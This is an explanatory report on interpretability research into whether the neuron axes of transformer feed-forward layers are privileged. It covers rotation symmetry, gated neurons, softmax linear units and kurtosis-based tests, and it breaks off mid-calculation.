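# Whether the feed-forward neuron basis is privileged in trained transformers

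## What are the neurons of a feed-forward layer, and what would make their axes privileged?

A neural network holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, and each list can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. A set of axes, or basis, is privileged if the network's architecture or training has made it different from axes chosen at random. This report is about the axes that correspond to individual hidden units, or neurons, in the feed-forward layers of transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, disagree about how much they can learn from a single neuron.

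### The layer and its neurons

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads the vector through a linear map and adds its output back to it. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), work on each token's vector separately and hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

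Write x for the vector that reaches a feed-forward layer at one token, and d for the number of its entries. The layer adds this to the residual stream:

W_out φ(W_in x + b)

W_in is a matrix of weights with m rows and d columns, so W_in x has m entries. The vector b holds m constants called biases. The nonlinear function φ acts on each entry separately. W_out has d rows and m columns and maps the result back to d entries. Typically m is four times d. The simplest φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero; GELU and Swish are similar but smoother. Many models also normalise x first, and some add a second bias at the end, but neither affects what follows.

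A neuron is one of the m entries in the middle. Its value before φ is the pre-activation and its value after φ the post-activation. If w_i is row i of W_in and v_i is column i of W_out, the layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron:

φ(w_1·x + b_1) v_1 + … + φ(w_m·x + b_m) v_m

Neuron i uses the dot product w_i·x to read how far the residual stream x points along one direction, w_i, and writes a multiple of another direction, v_i. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes this as a lookup: w_i is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and v_i is the value it retrieves. The paper conjectured that v_i represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the two directions in 12 models. They found many neurons that write roughly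 the direction they read, which strengthens it, and others that write its opposite, which weakens it. Strengthening dominates in the early-middle layers, and later layers lean towards weakening.

The models in that comparison, among them Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use a gated version of the layer. Each neuron has two reading vectors, g_i and u_i, and in the common SwiGLU variant its post-activation is Swish(g_i·x) times (u_i·x). Roughly, g_i determines whether the neuron is on, and u_i sets the size and sign of its post-activation. A gated neuron can therefore subtract v_i as strongly as it can add it, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts each gated neuron as two units, one per sign. The multiplication is still elementwise, so a gated layer has one axis per neuron, as a plain layer does.

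### Axes and rotations

In a layer with only two neurons, the post-activations form a point in a plane, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis. These two axes are the neuron basis. Suppose one text produces the point (2, 0) and another produces (0, 2), so each text activates only one neuron.

Rotating both points by 45 degrees about the origin, which is equivalent to rotating the axes the other way, moves them to (1.41, 1.41) and (−1.41, 1.41). Each point is still at distance 2 from the origin, and the two are still 2.83 apart and at a right angle to each other. But neither point has a zero coordinate any more, and the second coordinate, which used to separate the two texts perfectly, is now the same for both.

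A random rotation in m dimensions is multiplication by a random orthogonal matrix. It also preserves every distance and angle while replacing all the axes, so any method that relies only on distances and angles gives the same answer before and after. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, point out that this is true of standard ways of comparing two models, or a model with a brain, so these comparisons cannot detect what the particular axes contribute.

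### Four claims under one word

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* says that a basis is privileged when something about the architecture encourages the properties a network represents to line up with the axes. This definition links an architectural cause to one effect, but researchers have since measured several effects, and a basis can be privileged in one respect but not in another.

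A basis is architecturally privileged if rotating its axes changes the function the network computes and adjusting the neighbouring weights cannot, in general, undo the change. A network without nonlinearities has no such basis. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) shows this with two layers that compute W_2 W_1 x. Putting a rotation O after the first layer and its inverse into the second gives W_2 O⁻¹ O W_1 x, which is the same function, although every hidden coordinate has changed its meaning. The residual stream has no architecturally privileged basis for the same reason, since layers read and write it linearly. In a feed-forward layer, the nonlinearity φ stands between the two matrices and acts on each axis separately, so the neuron basis is architecturally privileged even before training.

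The statistical claim is that a trained model's activations are distributed differently along the axes than they are after a random rotation. Usually the tails are heavier, with most values near zero and a few very large. Kurtosis summarises how heavy the tails are. This difference can arise without any architectural cause. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found very heavy tails along the coordinates of the residual stream in a 200-million-parameter model, and the tails vanished when they rotated the activations. They then trained a version whose normalisation step favoured no axis, and the heavy tails still appeared. Rotating all of this version's weights consistently left its performance practically unchanged. Since its function did not depend on the choice of axes, something in training must have produced the tails.

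The semantic claim is that a single axis carries more information about recognisable properties of the text, such as its language or the grammatical number of its subject, than a random direction does. A layer with ten thousand neurons gives ten thousand chances to find a correlation with any given property, so a neuron that tracks French text is weak evidence for the claim until someone has searched equally many random directions and found none that tracks it as well.

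The convergent claim is that separately trained models arrive at the same axes. The order of the neurons does not matter, because shuffling a layer's neurons together with their weights leaves its function unchanged. For gated neurons, a sign is also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of u_i and v_i together changes nothing, as Gerstner and Schütze note. Convergence can be tested without interpreting any neuron, so de Varda and colleagues treat it separately from the question of content.

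Brown and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, an axis can be important to one network without recurring in another. In one experiment they rotated a trained layer's pre-activations, froze the result, retrained everything after it, and then repeated this for each following layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and with several layers rotated the error rose about as much as if those layers had held random weights, so the axes evidently mattered to the network. In another experiment they paired the neurons of two separately trained networks as closely as possible and measured how well the partners correlated. The correlation stayed far from perfect and hardly changed as the networks grew wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. Language models may behave differently.

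The statistical, semantic and convergent claims can also each hold to a greater or lesser degree. When de Varda and colleagues matched residual-stream coordinates between pairs of language models, the average correlation was 0.27 along the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes gave a slightly higher correlation in all 12 pairs, but a rotation chosen to give the best match gave a much higher one than either. A yes-or-no answer would misdescribe this result, and the same may be true of neurons.

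### Features, superposition and a neuron with two meanings

A property of the input that a network represents is usually called a "feature". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of the term without committing to any, and it is still vague. Most researchers take a feature to be a direction in activation space. The hidden vector is then a weighted sum of the directions for the features present, with each weight giving the strength of its feature. These directions do not have to be axes.

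It also does not require that there be only as many features as dimensions. Superposition represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. Take three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, a reading along the first arrow gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. If two features are present at once, the reading along each one's arrow is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. High-dimensional spaces have far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so they have room for many features.

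Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic (responding to several unrelated properties) rather than monosemantic (responding to one). In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also show that superposition is not the only possible cause. Suppose that four features are equally common and never occur together, that each calls for a different next token, and that the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the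 polysemantic neuron, even though no features are in superposition. Some neurons may also only seem polysemantic. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is motivated by Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from a neuron generalising across patterns that are in fact related.

A polysemantic neuron can still lie on a privileged axis. In a hypothetical layer of 1,000 neurons, each token activates about 100, with post-activations of around 4. Neuron 7 has the value 4 on cooking recipes and chess notation, each of which makes up 1% of all tokens, and 0 on everything else. When it is active, the probability that the text is a recipe rises from 1% to 50%. A random direction mixes all 1,000 neurons with weights of about 0.03 each. The activation along that direction typically has a magnitude of about 1.3, and neuron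 7 contributes only about 0.13 of it, so unless other neurons also respond to recipes, it provides almost no information about whether the text is a recipe.

Axis 7 is therefore privileged in the semantic sense. It is also privileged in the statistical sense, because its activation is zero on 98% of tokens and far from zero on the rest. If a second training run produced the same odd pairing of recipes with chess, it would be privileged in the convergent sense too. But the neuron is not monosemantic, since an axis can be more meaningful than random directions and still fall well short of having one clean meaning. A direction can also be monosemantic without being a neuron's axis. If some property always produced the point (1, 1) in the two-neuron layer, and nothing else did, the diagonal would be monosemantic and neither axis would be.

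### What depends on the answer

If the neuron axes were arbitrary in the semantic sense, reading or deleting single neurons would reveal no more than doing the same with random directions. If the axes are privileged, studying neurons one at a time is justified, and methods that ignore the axes discard information.

For several years the field has largely bet against neurons. Its main replacement is the sparse dictionary, a learned and usually larger set of directions of which only a few are active at once. The sparse autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues approximates a layer's vector of post-activations h as

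h ≈ c + f_1 d_1 + … + f_n d_n

where c is a constant vector, the d's are the learned directions, and a small auxiliary network computes the strengths f from h. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large strengths, which drives most of them to zero. In their main example 4,096 directions took the place of 512 neurons. A transcoder, the other common kind, learns to predict the layer's output from its input through sparse units, and so can stand in for the whole layer.

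The formula looks much like the layer's own sum over neurons. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* that the feed-forward layer already breaks its output into vectors, each with a strength, so the neurons are a dictionary built into the model. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists some practical advantages of using neurons. Researchers can study the network directly instead of through a second trained model, remove neurons to see what they do, and repeat the same reading at a later point in training.

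Interest in neurons has therefore revived. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse an account of how a model reaches an answer as autoencoder features do, and Shabalin and Piotrowski find that many transcoder features closely copy single neurons. A semantically privileged basis would help explain both results, but it would not imply that neurons are the best available units, because a learned dictionary might still outperform them by as much as they outperform random directions.

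## Why does an elementwise nonlinearity single out the neuron axes?

### Rotating the residual stream

The weights around the residual stream can absorb any rotation of it, because they read and write it linearly. To replace every residual-stream vector x with Rx, where R is a rotation matrix, multiply each matrix that reads the stream by R⁻¹ on its right, and each matrix that writes to it by R on its left. A feed-forward layer now receives Rx and computes

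(W_in R⁻¹)(Rx) + b = W_in x + b

so its pre-activations are the same as before. It then adds R W_out φ(W_in x + b) to the stream, which is its old output in the new coordinates. The matrix that turns the final vector into predictions undoes R in the same way, so the predictions stay exactly the same. The normalisation steps need a little care, because some versions subtract the mean of the coordinates and so treat one direction specially, but dividing a vector by its length favours no axis.

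### Rotating the hidden layer

The same trick fails inside the feed-forward layer. The pre-activations are z = W_in x + b. Replacing W_in with QW_in and b with Qb, where Q is a rotation, turns z into Qz and changes the post-activations from φ(z) to φ(Qz). To restore the layer's output, the next matrix must turn φ(Qz) back into φ(z). Multiplying by Q⁻¹ does this only if φ(Qz) equals Qφ(z).

Rotating a vector, applying ReLU and rotating back can give a different result from applying ReLU directly. Let z = (1, −1), and let Q rotate the plane anticlockwise by 45 degrees. Applied directly, ReLU replaces the negative entry with zero and gives (1, 0). Applying Q first moves the point to about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged because it has no negative entry. Rotating back then returns the original point, (1, −1).

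No matrix other than Q⁻¹ can make the repair either, as a second point shows. For z = (0, −1), ReLU gives (0, 0), while rotating first gives (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0). A matrix that repaired both points would have to send (1.41, 0) to (1, 0) and half of the first input, (0.71, 0), to (0, 0). But halving a matrix's input also halves its output, so a matrix that repaired the first point would send (0.71, 0) to (0.5, 0) instead.

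In a real layer the hidden space has more dimensions than the residual stream, so the pre-activations occupy only a lower-dimensional slice of it. A choice of W_out that undoes a rotation of the pre-activations would need to work only on that slice, but for typical weights no such choice exists. Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the layer's output along the inputs x where w_i·x + b_i = 0. The output weights determine how sharp each crease is, but not where it lies. A random rotation replaces every w_i with a mixture of all of them, which moves the creases, and no choice of W_out can move them back.

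### The maps that do pass through

If an invertible matrix A is applied before the nonlinearity φ, W_out can compensate when some matrix B satisfies φ(Az) = Bφ(z) for every z, by absorbing the inverse of B. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) proved that if φ is neither constant nor linear, and has a derivative at all but finitely many points, then any such A can only reorder the coordinates and rescale each one.

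The proof is short. Differentiating entry i of both sides with respect to z_j gives

φ′(a_i1 z_1 + … + a_im z_m) a_ij = b_ij φ′(z_j)

Suppose row i of A had two nonzero entries, a_ij and a_ik. If we hold z_j fixed and vary z_k, the right-hand side stays constant but the left-hand side changes, because the slope of a nonlinear function varies. So no row can have two nonzero entries. Since A is invertible, each row must have exactly one, and these entries must fall in different columns. A random rotation almost never has this form, because practically all its entries are nonzero.

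The permitted rescalings depend on φ. ReLU(cz) equals c ReLU(z) for every positive c, so ReLU layers allow permutations and positive rescalings. GELU allows only permutations, although rescaling nearly works far from zero, where GELU is very close to ReLU. Tanh allows permutations and sign changes. None of these maps mixes two neurons. Conversely, Godfrey and colleagues proved that for ReLU, any finite set of directions that all the permitted maps preserve must lie along the axes. One could therefore recover the neuron axes from the layer's symmetries without running any data through it.

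They also checked the algebra on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer's pre-activations, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. A random rotation reduced accuracy far more than a random permutation combined with positive rescaling. The permuted networks serve as a control, showing that the rotation's damage does not come simply from disturbing a trained layer.

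### Gated neurons

In a gated layer, let w_gate and w_up be a neuron's two reading vectors, and let g = w_gate·x and u = w_up·x be the two numbers they read. The post-activation is

a = σ(g)u

where σ is Swish or GELU. The product pairs each gate with its own partner, and a rotation of the hidden layer would mix the pairs, so the symmetry argument carries over. Permutations still pass through. So does any nonzero rescaling of u, because W_out can undo it.

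Since a gated neuron reads two directions, it is less clear what input it detects. Shabalin and Piotrowski derive an answer for neurons that are strongly active. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g (Swish of 4 is 3.93), so a is approximately gu. This is bilinear: for a fixed g it is proportional to u, and for a fixed u it is proportional to g. The gradient of a, meaning the direction in which a small change to x raises a fastest, is then approximately

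u w_gate + g w_up

This is a multiple of w_up + w_gate if u = g, and of w_up − w_gate if u = −g. In the second case a is negative, and moving x along w_gate − w_up decreases it further. A strongly active gated neuron therefore responds to one direction when its activation is positive and to another when it is negative.

The derivation assumes that g and u are similar in size. There is a reason to expect this if the two reading vectors are equally long and at right angles. For inputs of a given length in the plane they span, the product gu is then largest in magnitude halfway between them. Suppose both vectors have length 1, and compare four inputs that all have length 4.24. With Swish as the gate, the neuron behaves as follows:

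| g | u | post-activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.6 |
| 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.4 |

The neuron barely responds to the last input, because Swish of −3 is only −0.14.

In the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that Shabalin and Piotrowski surveyed, the two reading vectors are nearly perpendicular, and g is rarely negative when a neuron activates strongly. They also averaged the gradient direction over strong activations for 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, and the averages roughly matched the prediction. They compare these two directions with transcoder features when they count each neuron as two units. The approximation covers only strong activations, and a weakly active neuron may be sensitive to a different mixture of its two reading vectors.

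### Layers that only multiply

Strongly active gated neurons come close to multiplying their two readings. If a layer dropped σ and computed a = gu throughout, part of the symmetry argument would still hold. The multiplication would still be elementwise, and when g and u are the same reading, the neuron would compute a square. Squaring is an elementwise nonlinearity, and by the theorem of Godfrey and colleagues it commutes only with permutations and nonzero rescalings.

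But the neuron no longer picks out a single direction for each sign. Reversing x reverses both g and u and leaves their product the same, so the input with g = u = −3, which the gated neuron almost ignored, now gives 9, as does its opposite. The identity

gu = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

makes the geometry explicit. The neuron squares how far x extends along w_up + w_gate, in either direction, and subtracts the corresponding square for w_up − w_gate.

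A purely bilinear layer also has no creases, so for some output weights, rotating the neuron axes leaves its function unchanged. For example, if two neurons compute z_1² and z_2² and both write along the vector v, their combined output is (z_1² + z_2²)v. Every rotation preserves z_1² + z_2², the squared length of (z_1, z_2), so the layer computes the same function whichever perpendicular axes it uses in that plane. If the two neurons write along different vectors, this freedom disappears. A 45-degree rotation, for example, would produce terms in z_1z_2, and the output weights could cancel them only by giving z_1² and z_2² the same output vector.

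Whether the axes of a bilinear layer are architecturally privileged therefore depends partly on its weights. Leaving biases aside, each entry of the layer's output is a quadratic function of x, which a symmetric matrix describes completely. The eigenvectors of that matrix are a natural set of directions to study instead of neurons, and they need not coincide with any neuron's reading vectors. Even when a single neuron produces the whole output and its reading vectors, w_up and w_gate, are equally long, the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues are w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate.

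### From a theorem to a prediction

The symmetry argument is about functions, so it applies to a layer with random weights as much as to a trained one. The theorem does not imply that features will lie on the axes, which is a prediction about training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues say that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense if the basis is privileged, but they warn that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features align with neurons.

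One sign of the gap is that the theorem doesn't measure how far a function is from commuting with rotations. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a constant s instead of replacing them with zero, fails to commute with rotations at both s = 0.01 and s = 0.99. It commutes with them only at s = 1, where it becomes linear. Yet at s = 0.99 the function is so nearly linear that applying it in a rotated basis would make little practical difference, and it is hard to see how it could have much influence on what a network learns.

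An ordinary ReLU gives a better reason to expect pressure towards the axes. Suppose a two-neuron layer represents one feature by pre-activations of (1, −1) and another by (1, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so a linear layer would keep the features separate. But ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which is also its output when both features are present at half strength, so later layers cannot distinguish the two cases. If the features were on the axes instead, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), both would pass through ReLU unchanged.

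Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, accept that an elementwise nonlinearity creates an incentive to align features with neurons. But they expect superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, to outweigh this incentive when the network benefits enough from it. The symmetry argument also doesn't determine which directions will attract activations. If the axes are special, so are the diagonals farthest from them, and training could favour those. Settling these questions requires experiments that change the nonlinearity and measure the effect on activations.

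### Moving the axes of the nonlinearity

In an ordinary network the axes along which the nonlinearity acts are also the axes in which the computer stores the activations and the optimizer updates the weights. If activations gather there, any of these could be the reason. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated them by applying tanh along a different set of perpendicular unit vectors b_1, …, b_n:

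σ(z) = tanh(z·b_1) b_1 + … + tanh(z·b_n) b_n

If the nonlinearity is responsible for alignment, activations should gather around the b's and ignore the ordinary coordinate axes.

Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits and small photographs. As far as possible, the rest of the setup favoured no axes. Bird drew the initial weights from a normal distribution, used no normalisation or regularisation, and trained with gradient descent with momentum rather than Adam, which adjusts each coordinate separately. The networks reconstructed images instead of classifying them because a classifier's output has one coordinate per class, which introduces axes of its own. In the main experiments, no activation function came directly before the layer under study, so tanh could not shape that layer's activations by bounding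 them.

Bird measured alignment by rotating a cone's axis within the plane through two of the b's. At each angle, Bird counted the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone, which in the main experiments extended about 26 degrees from its axis. If activations cluster around the b's, this fraction peaks when the cone points along each b. Repeating the sweep for every pair of b's shows the alignment across the whole layer.

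In a network with a 24-unit middle layer, this pattern was absent before training and clear afterwards, with peaks at the b's. In another network, Bird repeated the count with planes through the ordinary coordinate axes and with planes through random directions, and found almost no signal in either case. The activations followed the nonlinearity when it moved, so the nonlinearity must have caused the alignment.

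Whether activations gathered around the b's or away from them was less predictable. When Bird replaced the b's with one more vector than the space has dimensions, evenly spread, activations gathered as far from these vectors as possible in the smaller networks, but around them in the larger ones. With many more vectors than dimensions, both outcomes occurred. Even with ordinary perpendicular axes, a few networks showed the pattern only with a wider cone, which suggests looser clusters. So the experiments support a weaker claim than the usual one, namely that the nonlinearity determines the frame around which activations organise, and that activations often, but not always, cluster around its axes.

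The results also give little evidence about what the directions mean. Bird found a few that seemed to track a recognisable property, such as sky and water in a photograph, but selected them by hand and interpreted them by eye. The networks were tiny compared with language models, and the experiment deliberately excluded other influences. It therefore shows that a nonlinearity can align activations by itself, but doesn't measure how much of the alignment in an ordinary transformer is due to the nonlinearity.

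A follow-up removed the axes altogether. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared elementwise tanh with

f(z) = tanh(‖z‖) z/‖z‖

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. This function shortens a vector without turning it, so it commutes with every rotation, and along the coordinate axes it agrees exactly with elementwise tanh. With the elementwise version, activations tended to collapse into separate clusters arranged around the axes. With the symmetric version they tended to stay spread out. Variants of leaky ReLU behaved in the same way. A function can therefore be nonlinear without drawing activations to any axes, provided that it treats all directions alike. In preliminary results the clustering went with slightly worse reconstruction, which hints that alignment may be a side effect of the function's shape and of no benefit to the network.

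### Removing a ReLU from an image classifier

Godfrey and colleagues similarly tested whether rotating a layer makes its units less interpretable. They used network dissection, which counts how many units in an image classifier match a labelled visual concept, and repeated the count after rotating the layer by increasing amounts. In a standard ResNet-50, whose blocks end in a ReLU, the count fell as the rotation grew. When they trained a version without that final ReLU, rotation did not reduce the count. In a ConvNeXt, another image classifier with no activation function at that point, the count rose.

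This supports the semantic claim as well as the statistical one, since the advantage of single units disappeared without the nonlinearity. However, the comparison is imperfect because the networks without the final ReLU had far fewer units that matched any concept to begin with, so that number had less room to fall.

### Softmax linear units

In language models, Elhage and colleagues had already tried in 2022 to strengthen alignment by design. They replaced GELU with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

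SoLU(z) = z × softmax(z)

Softmax turns the entries of z into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest entries getting most of the total, and the function multiplies each entry by its share. It maps (4, 0, 0, 0) to roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length, but each entry's share is only a quarter, so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), a quarter as long as the input. The function therefore shrinks a feature more when it is spread across several neurons than when it lies along one.

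SoLU alone made neurons look much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. With a normalisation step (LayerNorm) added directly after SoLU, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

The researchers then rated neurons themselves, without knowing which model each came from. For each of five model sizes, they drew 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart. A rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages that strongly activated the neuron, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons were marked interpretable. At 64 layers, the gap shrank to 33% against 42%. The ratings were partly subjective, as one of the three raters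 marked only about 20% of ordinary neurons interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%. The extra normalisation also explains some of the improvement, because a 16-layer model that had it but kept the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the two.

That normalisation step complicates the result. LayerNorm rescales its input to a standard size, so it can restore a spread-out feature that SoLU has shrunk. It also cancels the softmax denominator, which is the same for every neuron, so the combination equals LayerNorm applied to z × exp(z). The competition between neurons therefore changes the activations that a researcher inspects, but not LayerNorm's output.

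Elhage and colleagues suspected that features that did not fit on single neurons were passing through SoLU as small activations. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Far more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words after the normalisation step than before it. The sorting was informal and not blind, but together with the loss and recovery of performance, it suggests that the models depended on features not aligned with neurons and that SoLU had made some of these features harder to see.

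They later became more pessimistic about the rating method, since a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active. The study shows that changing the nonlinearity can make more neurons look interpretable. But it didn't include ratings of random directions, so it doesn't show whether the 35% in ordinary models was better than chance.

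## How does the kurtosis test work, and what can it miss?

In the kurtosis test of the statistical claim, researchers measure how heavy the tails of the activations are along the neuron axes, apply a random rotation, and measure again. The rotation provides the comparison with random directions that the SoLU ratings lacked. The test also needs no human rater, so researchers can apply it to every neuron in a layer.

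### What kurtosis measures

For a quantity a with mean μ and standard deviation σ, kurtosis is the average of

((a − μ)/σ)⁴

The fourth power makes rare, extreme values dominate. A value half a standard deviation from the mean contributes about 0.06 to the average, while a value ten standard deviations away contributes 10,000. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, a uniform distribution 1.8, and a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides, 6. Kurtosis has no upper limit. Excess kurtosis subtracts 3, so a Gaussian scores zero.

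If a neuron is either off or on at one fixed strength, and is on for a fraction p of tokens, its kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3. The hypothetical neuron that responds to recipes and chess notation, and so is on for 2% of tokens, has a kurtosis of 48. A neuron that is on for half of tokens has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. A neuron that is on for 21% of tokens has a kurtosis of 3, the same as a Gaussian, even though its two-valued distribution is far from Gaussian.

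### Two versions of the test

A layer's activations can be arranged in a table with one row per token and one column per neuron. One version of the kurtosis test computes the kurtosis of each row, so the sample is one token's coordinates. Elhage and colleagues used this version in their 2023 study of the residual stream and averaged the results over many tokens. The other version computes the kurtosis of each column, so the sample is one coordinate's values on many tokens. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses the column version to compare directions in the residual stream.

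Neuroscientists have long distinguished sparseness across neurons for a single stimulus from sparseness across stimuli for a single neuron. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, call the first "population sparseness" and the second "lifetime sparseness". The two can differ greatly in the same data. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* reports recordings from a visual area of the primate brain in which the mean kurtosis was 12.51 for single images across neurons and 3.50 for single neurons across images.

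Two artificial layers show how far apart the versions can be. In one, every activation is Gaussian with mean zero, but on 1% of tokens all the activations are ten times as large as on the rest. Each row then has a kurtosis of about 3. Each column mixes two Gaussians of different widths, and its kurtosis is

3 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 10⁴) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 10²)² ≈ 77

In the other layer, 1% of the neurons have activations ten times as large as the rest on every token. The kurtosis is about 77 across the neurons for a given token, but 3 across tokens for a given neuron. Neither layer contains a neuron that responds selectively to anything. Differences in scale between neurons can therefore look like heavy tails in the per-token version of the test, and differences in scale between tokens can do the same in the across-token version.

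### Why random directions should give 3

Elhage and colleagues assume that if a basis is not privileged, each feature lies along a random direction. Drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and then rescaling the vector to length 1 gives a random direction, so the coordinates of a feature's direction look like Gaussian draws. An activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, and a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian. The coordinates of a single token's vector should therefore look like draws from one Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3.

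A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. If every feature lay exactly on an axis and the features' strengths were Gaussian, the kurtosis would still be 3. The researchers thought this unlikely because many features are probably sparse.

Looking only for high kurtosis can also miss a privileged basis when activations avoid the axes, as Bird found in some small autoencoders. If activations sat at the corners of a cube centred on the origin, as far from the axes as possible, each coordinate would have a kurtosis of 1, so values below 3 are worth checking too. Averaging across neurons can hide a small group with high kurtosis. If 30 neurons out of 3,072 have an excess kurtosis of 20 and the others have none, the average excess is only 0.2, so the spread across neurons is more informative than the mean.

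### What a rotation does to one token

In the per-token version, the result after a random rotation is a mathematical certainty. Rotating any fixed vector at random produces a random direction of the same length, and kurtosis ignores length. The coordinates therefore have the same kurtosis as n independent Gaussian draws, where n is the number of coordinates. Its expected value is exactly

3(n − 1)/(n + 1)

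For n = 3,072, the hidden width of a layer that reads a 768-entry residual stream, this is 2.998. The value for a single token is typically within about 0.1 of that. The result does not depend on the model. A vector with one nonzero entry gives it, and so does a vector from an untrained network.

A kurtosis near 3 after rotation therefore confirms that the code works, which is partly how Elhage and colleagues used it, but it is not a finding about the network. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses rotations to make language models easier to store in low precision. It measured the kurtosis of the vectors that attention and feed-forward layers read from the residual stream in LLaMA-2 7B. The kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers and fell to about 3 in all of them after a random rotation. The values above 200 are informative about the model, but the fall to 3 mostly follows from geometry.

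Their experiments also show that bases with the same kurtosis can differ in other ways. They tested 100 random rotations of the model, rounding its weights and activations to 4 bits each time. Nearly any random rotation brings the kurtosis close to 3, yet average accuracy on reasoning tasks differed by 13 percentage points between the best and worst rotations.

### What a rotation does across tokens

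In the across-token version, the effect of a rotation depends on the data. The calculation uses the fourth central moment minus three times the squared variance, a quantity that equals excess kurtosis when the variance is 1. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) states that this quantity is additive for independent variables and that multiplying a variable by c multiplies the quantity by c⁴.

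Take n independent neurons, each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ. A direction w of length 1 reads off the mixture w_1a_1 + … + w_na_n, which also has variance 1. By the two properties, its excess kurtosis is

κ(w_1⁴ + … + w_n⁴)

Along a neuron axis, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the sum in brackets is 1. For a random direction, write each w_i as g_i/‖g‖, where the g's are independent standard Gaussians. The direction of g is independent of its length, so the average of w_i⁴ is the average of g_i⁴, which is 3, divided by the average of ‖g‖⁴, which is n(n + 2). Adding up n such terms gives an expected excess of

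3κ/(n + 2)

With n = 3,072 and κ = 100, this is about 0.1. So if the neurons have a kurtosis of 103, random directions have a kurtosis of only about 3.1, because each direction combines thousands of neurons and the rare large values of any one neuron have little effect on the total. If κ differs between neurons, the formula uses its mean.

Real neurons are not independent and differ in variance, and either fact can keep the tails of random directions heavy. If 30 of the 3,072 neurons carried nearly all the variance, a random direction would effectively mix only those 30, and its expected excess kurtosis would be about 300/32, or 9.4. Neurons that become large on the same tokens have a similar effect, as in the layer with uneven tokens, where a random direction has the same kurtosis of 77 as an axis. The rotated value in this version therefore has to be measured, and researchers need to report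 it alongside the value along the axes.

### Rectified noise passes the test

The nonlinearity in a feed-forward layer creates a kurtosis gap between axes and random directions on its own, whereas a gap in the residual stream needs another explanation because the architecture favours no axes there.

Let z be a standard Gaussian and r = ReLU(z). Half of the values of r are zero, so its second and fourth moments are half those of z. Its first four moments are

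E[r] = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, E[r²] = 1/2, E[r³] = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, E[r⁴] = 3/2

The variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The fourth central moment is

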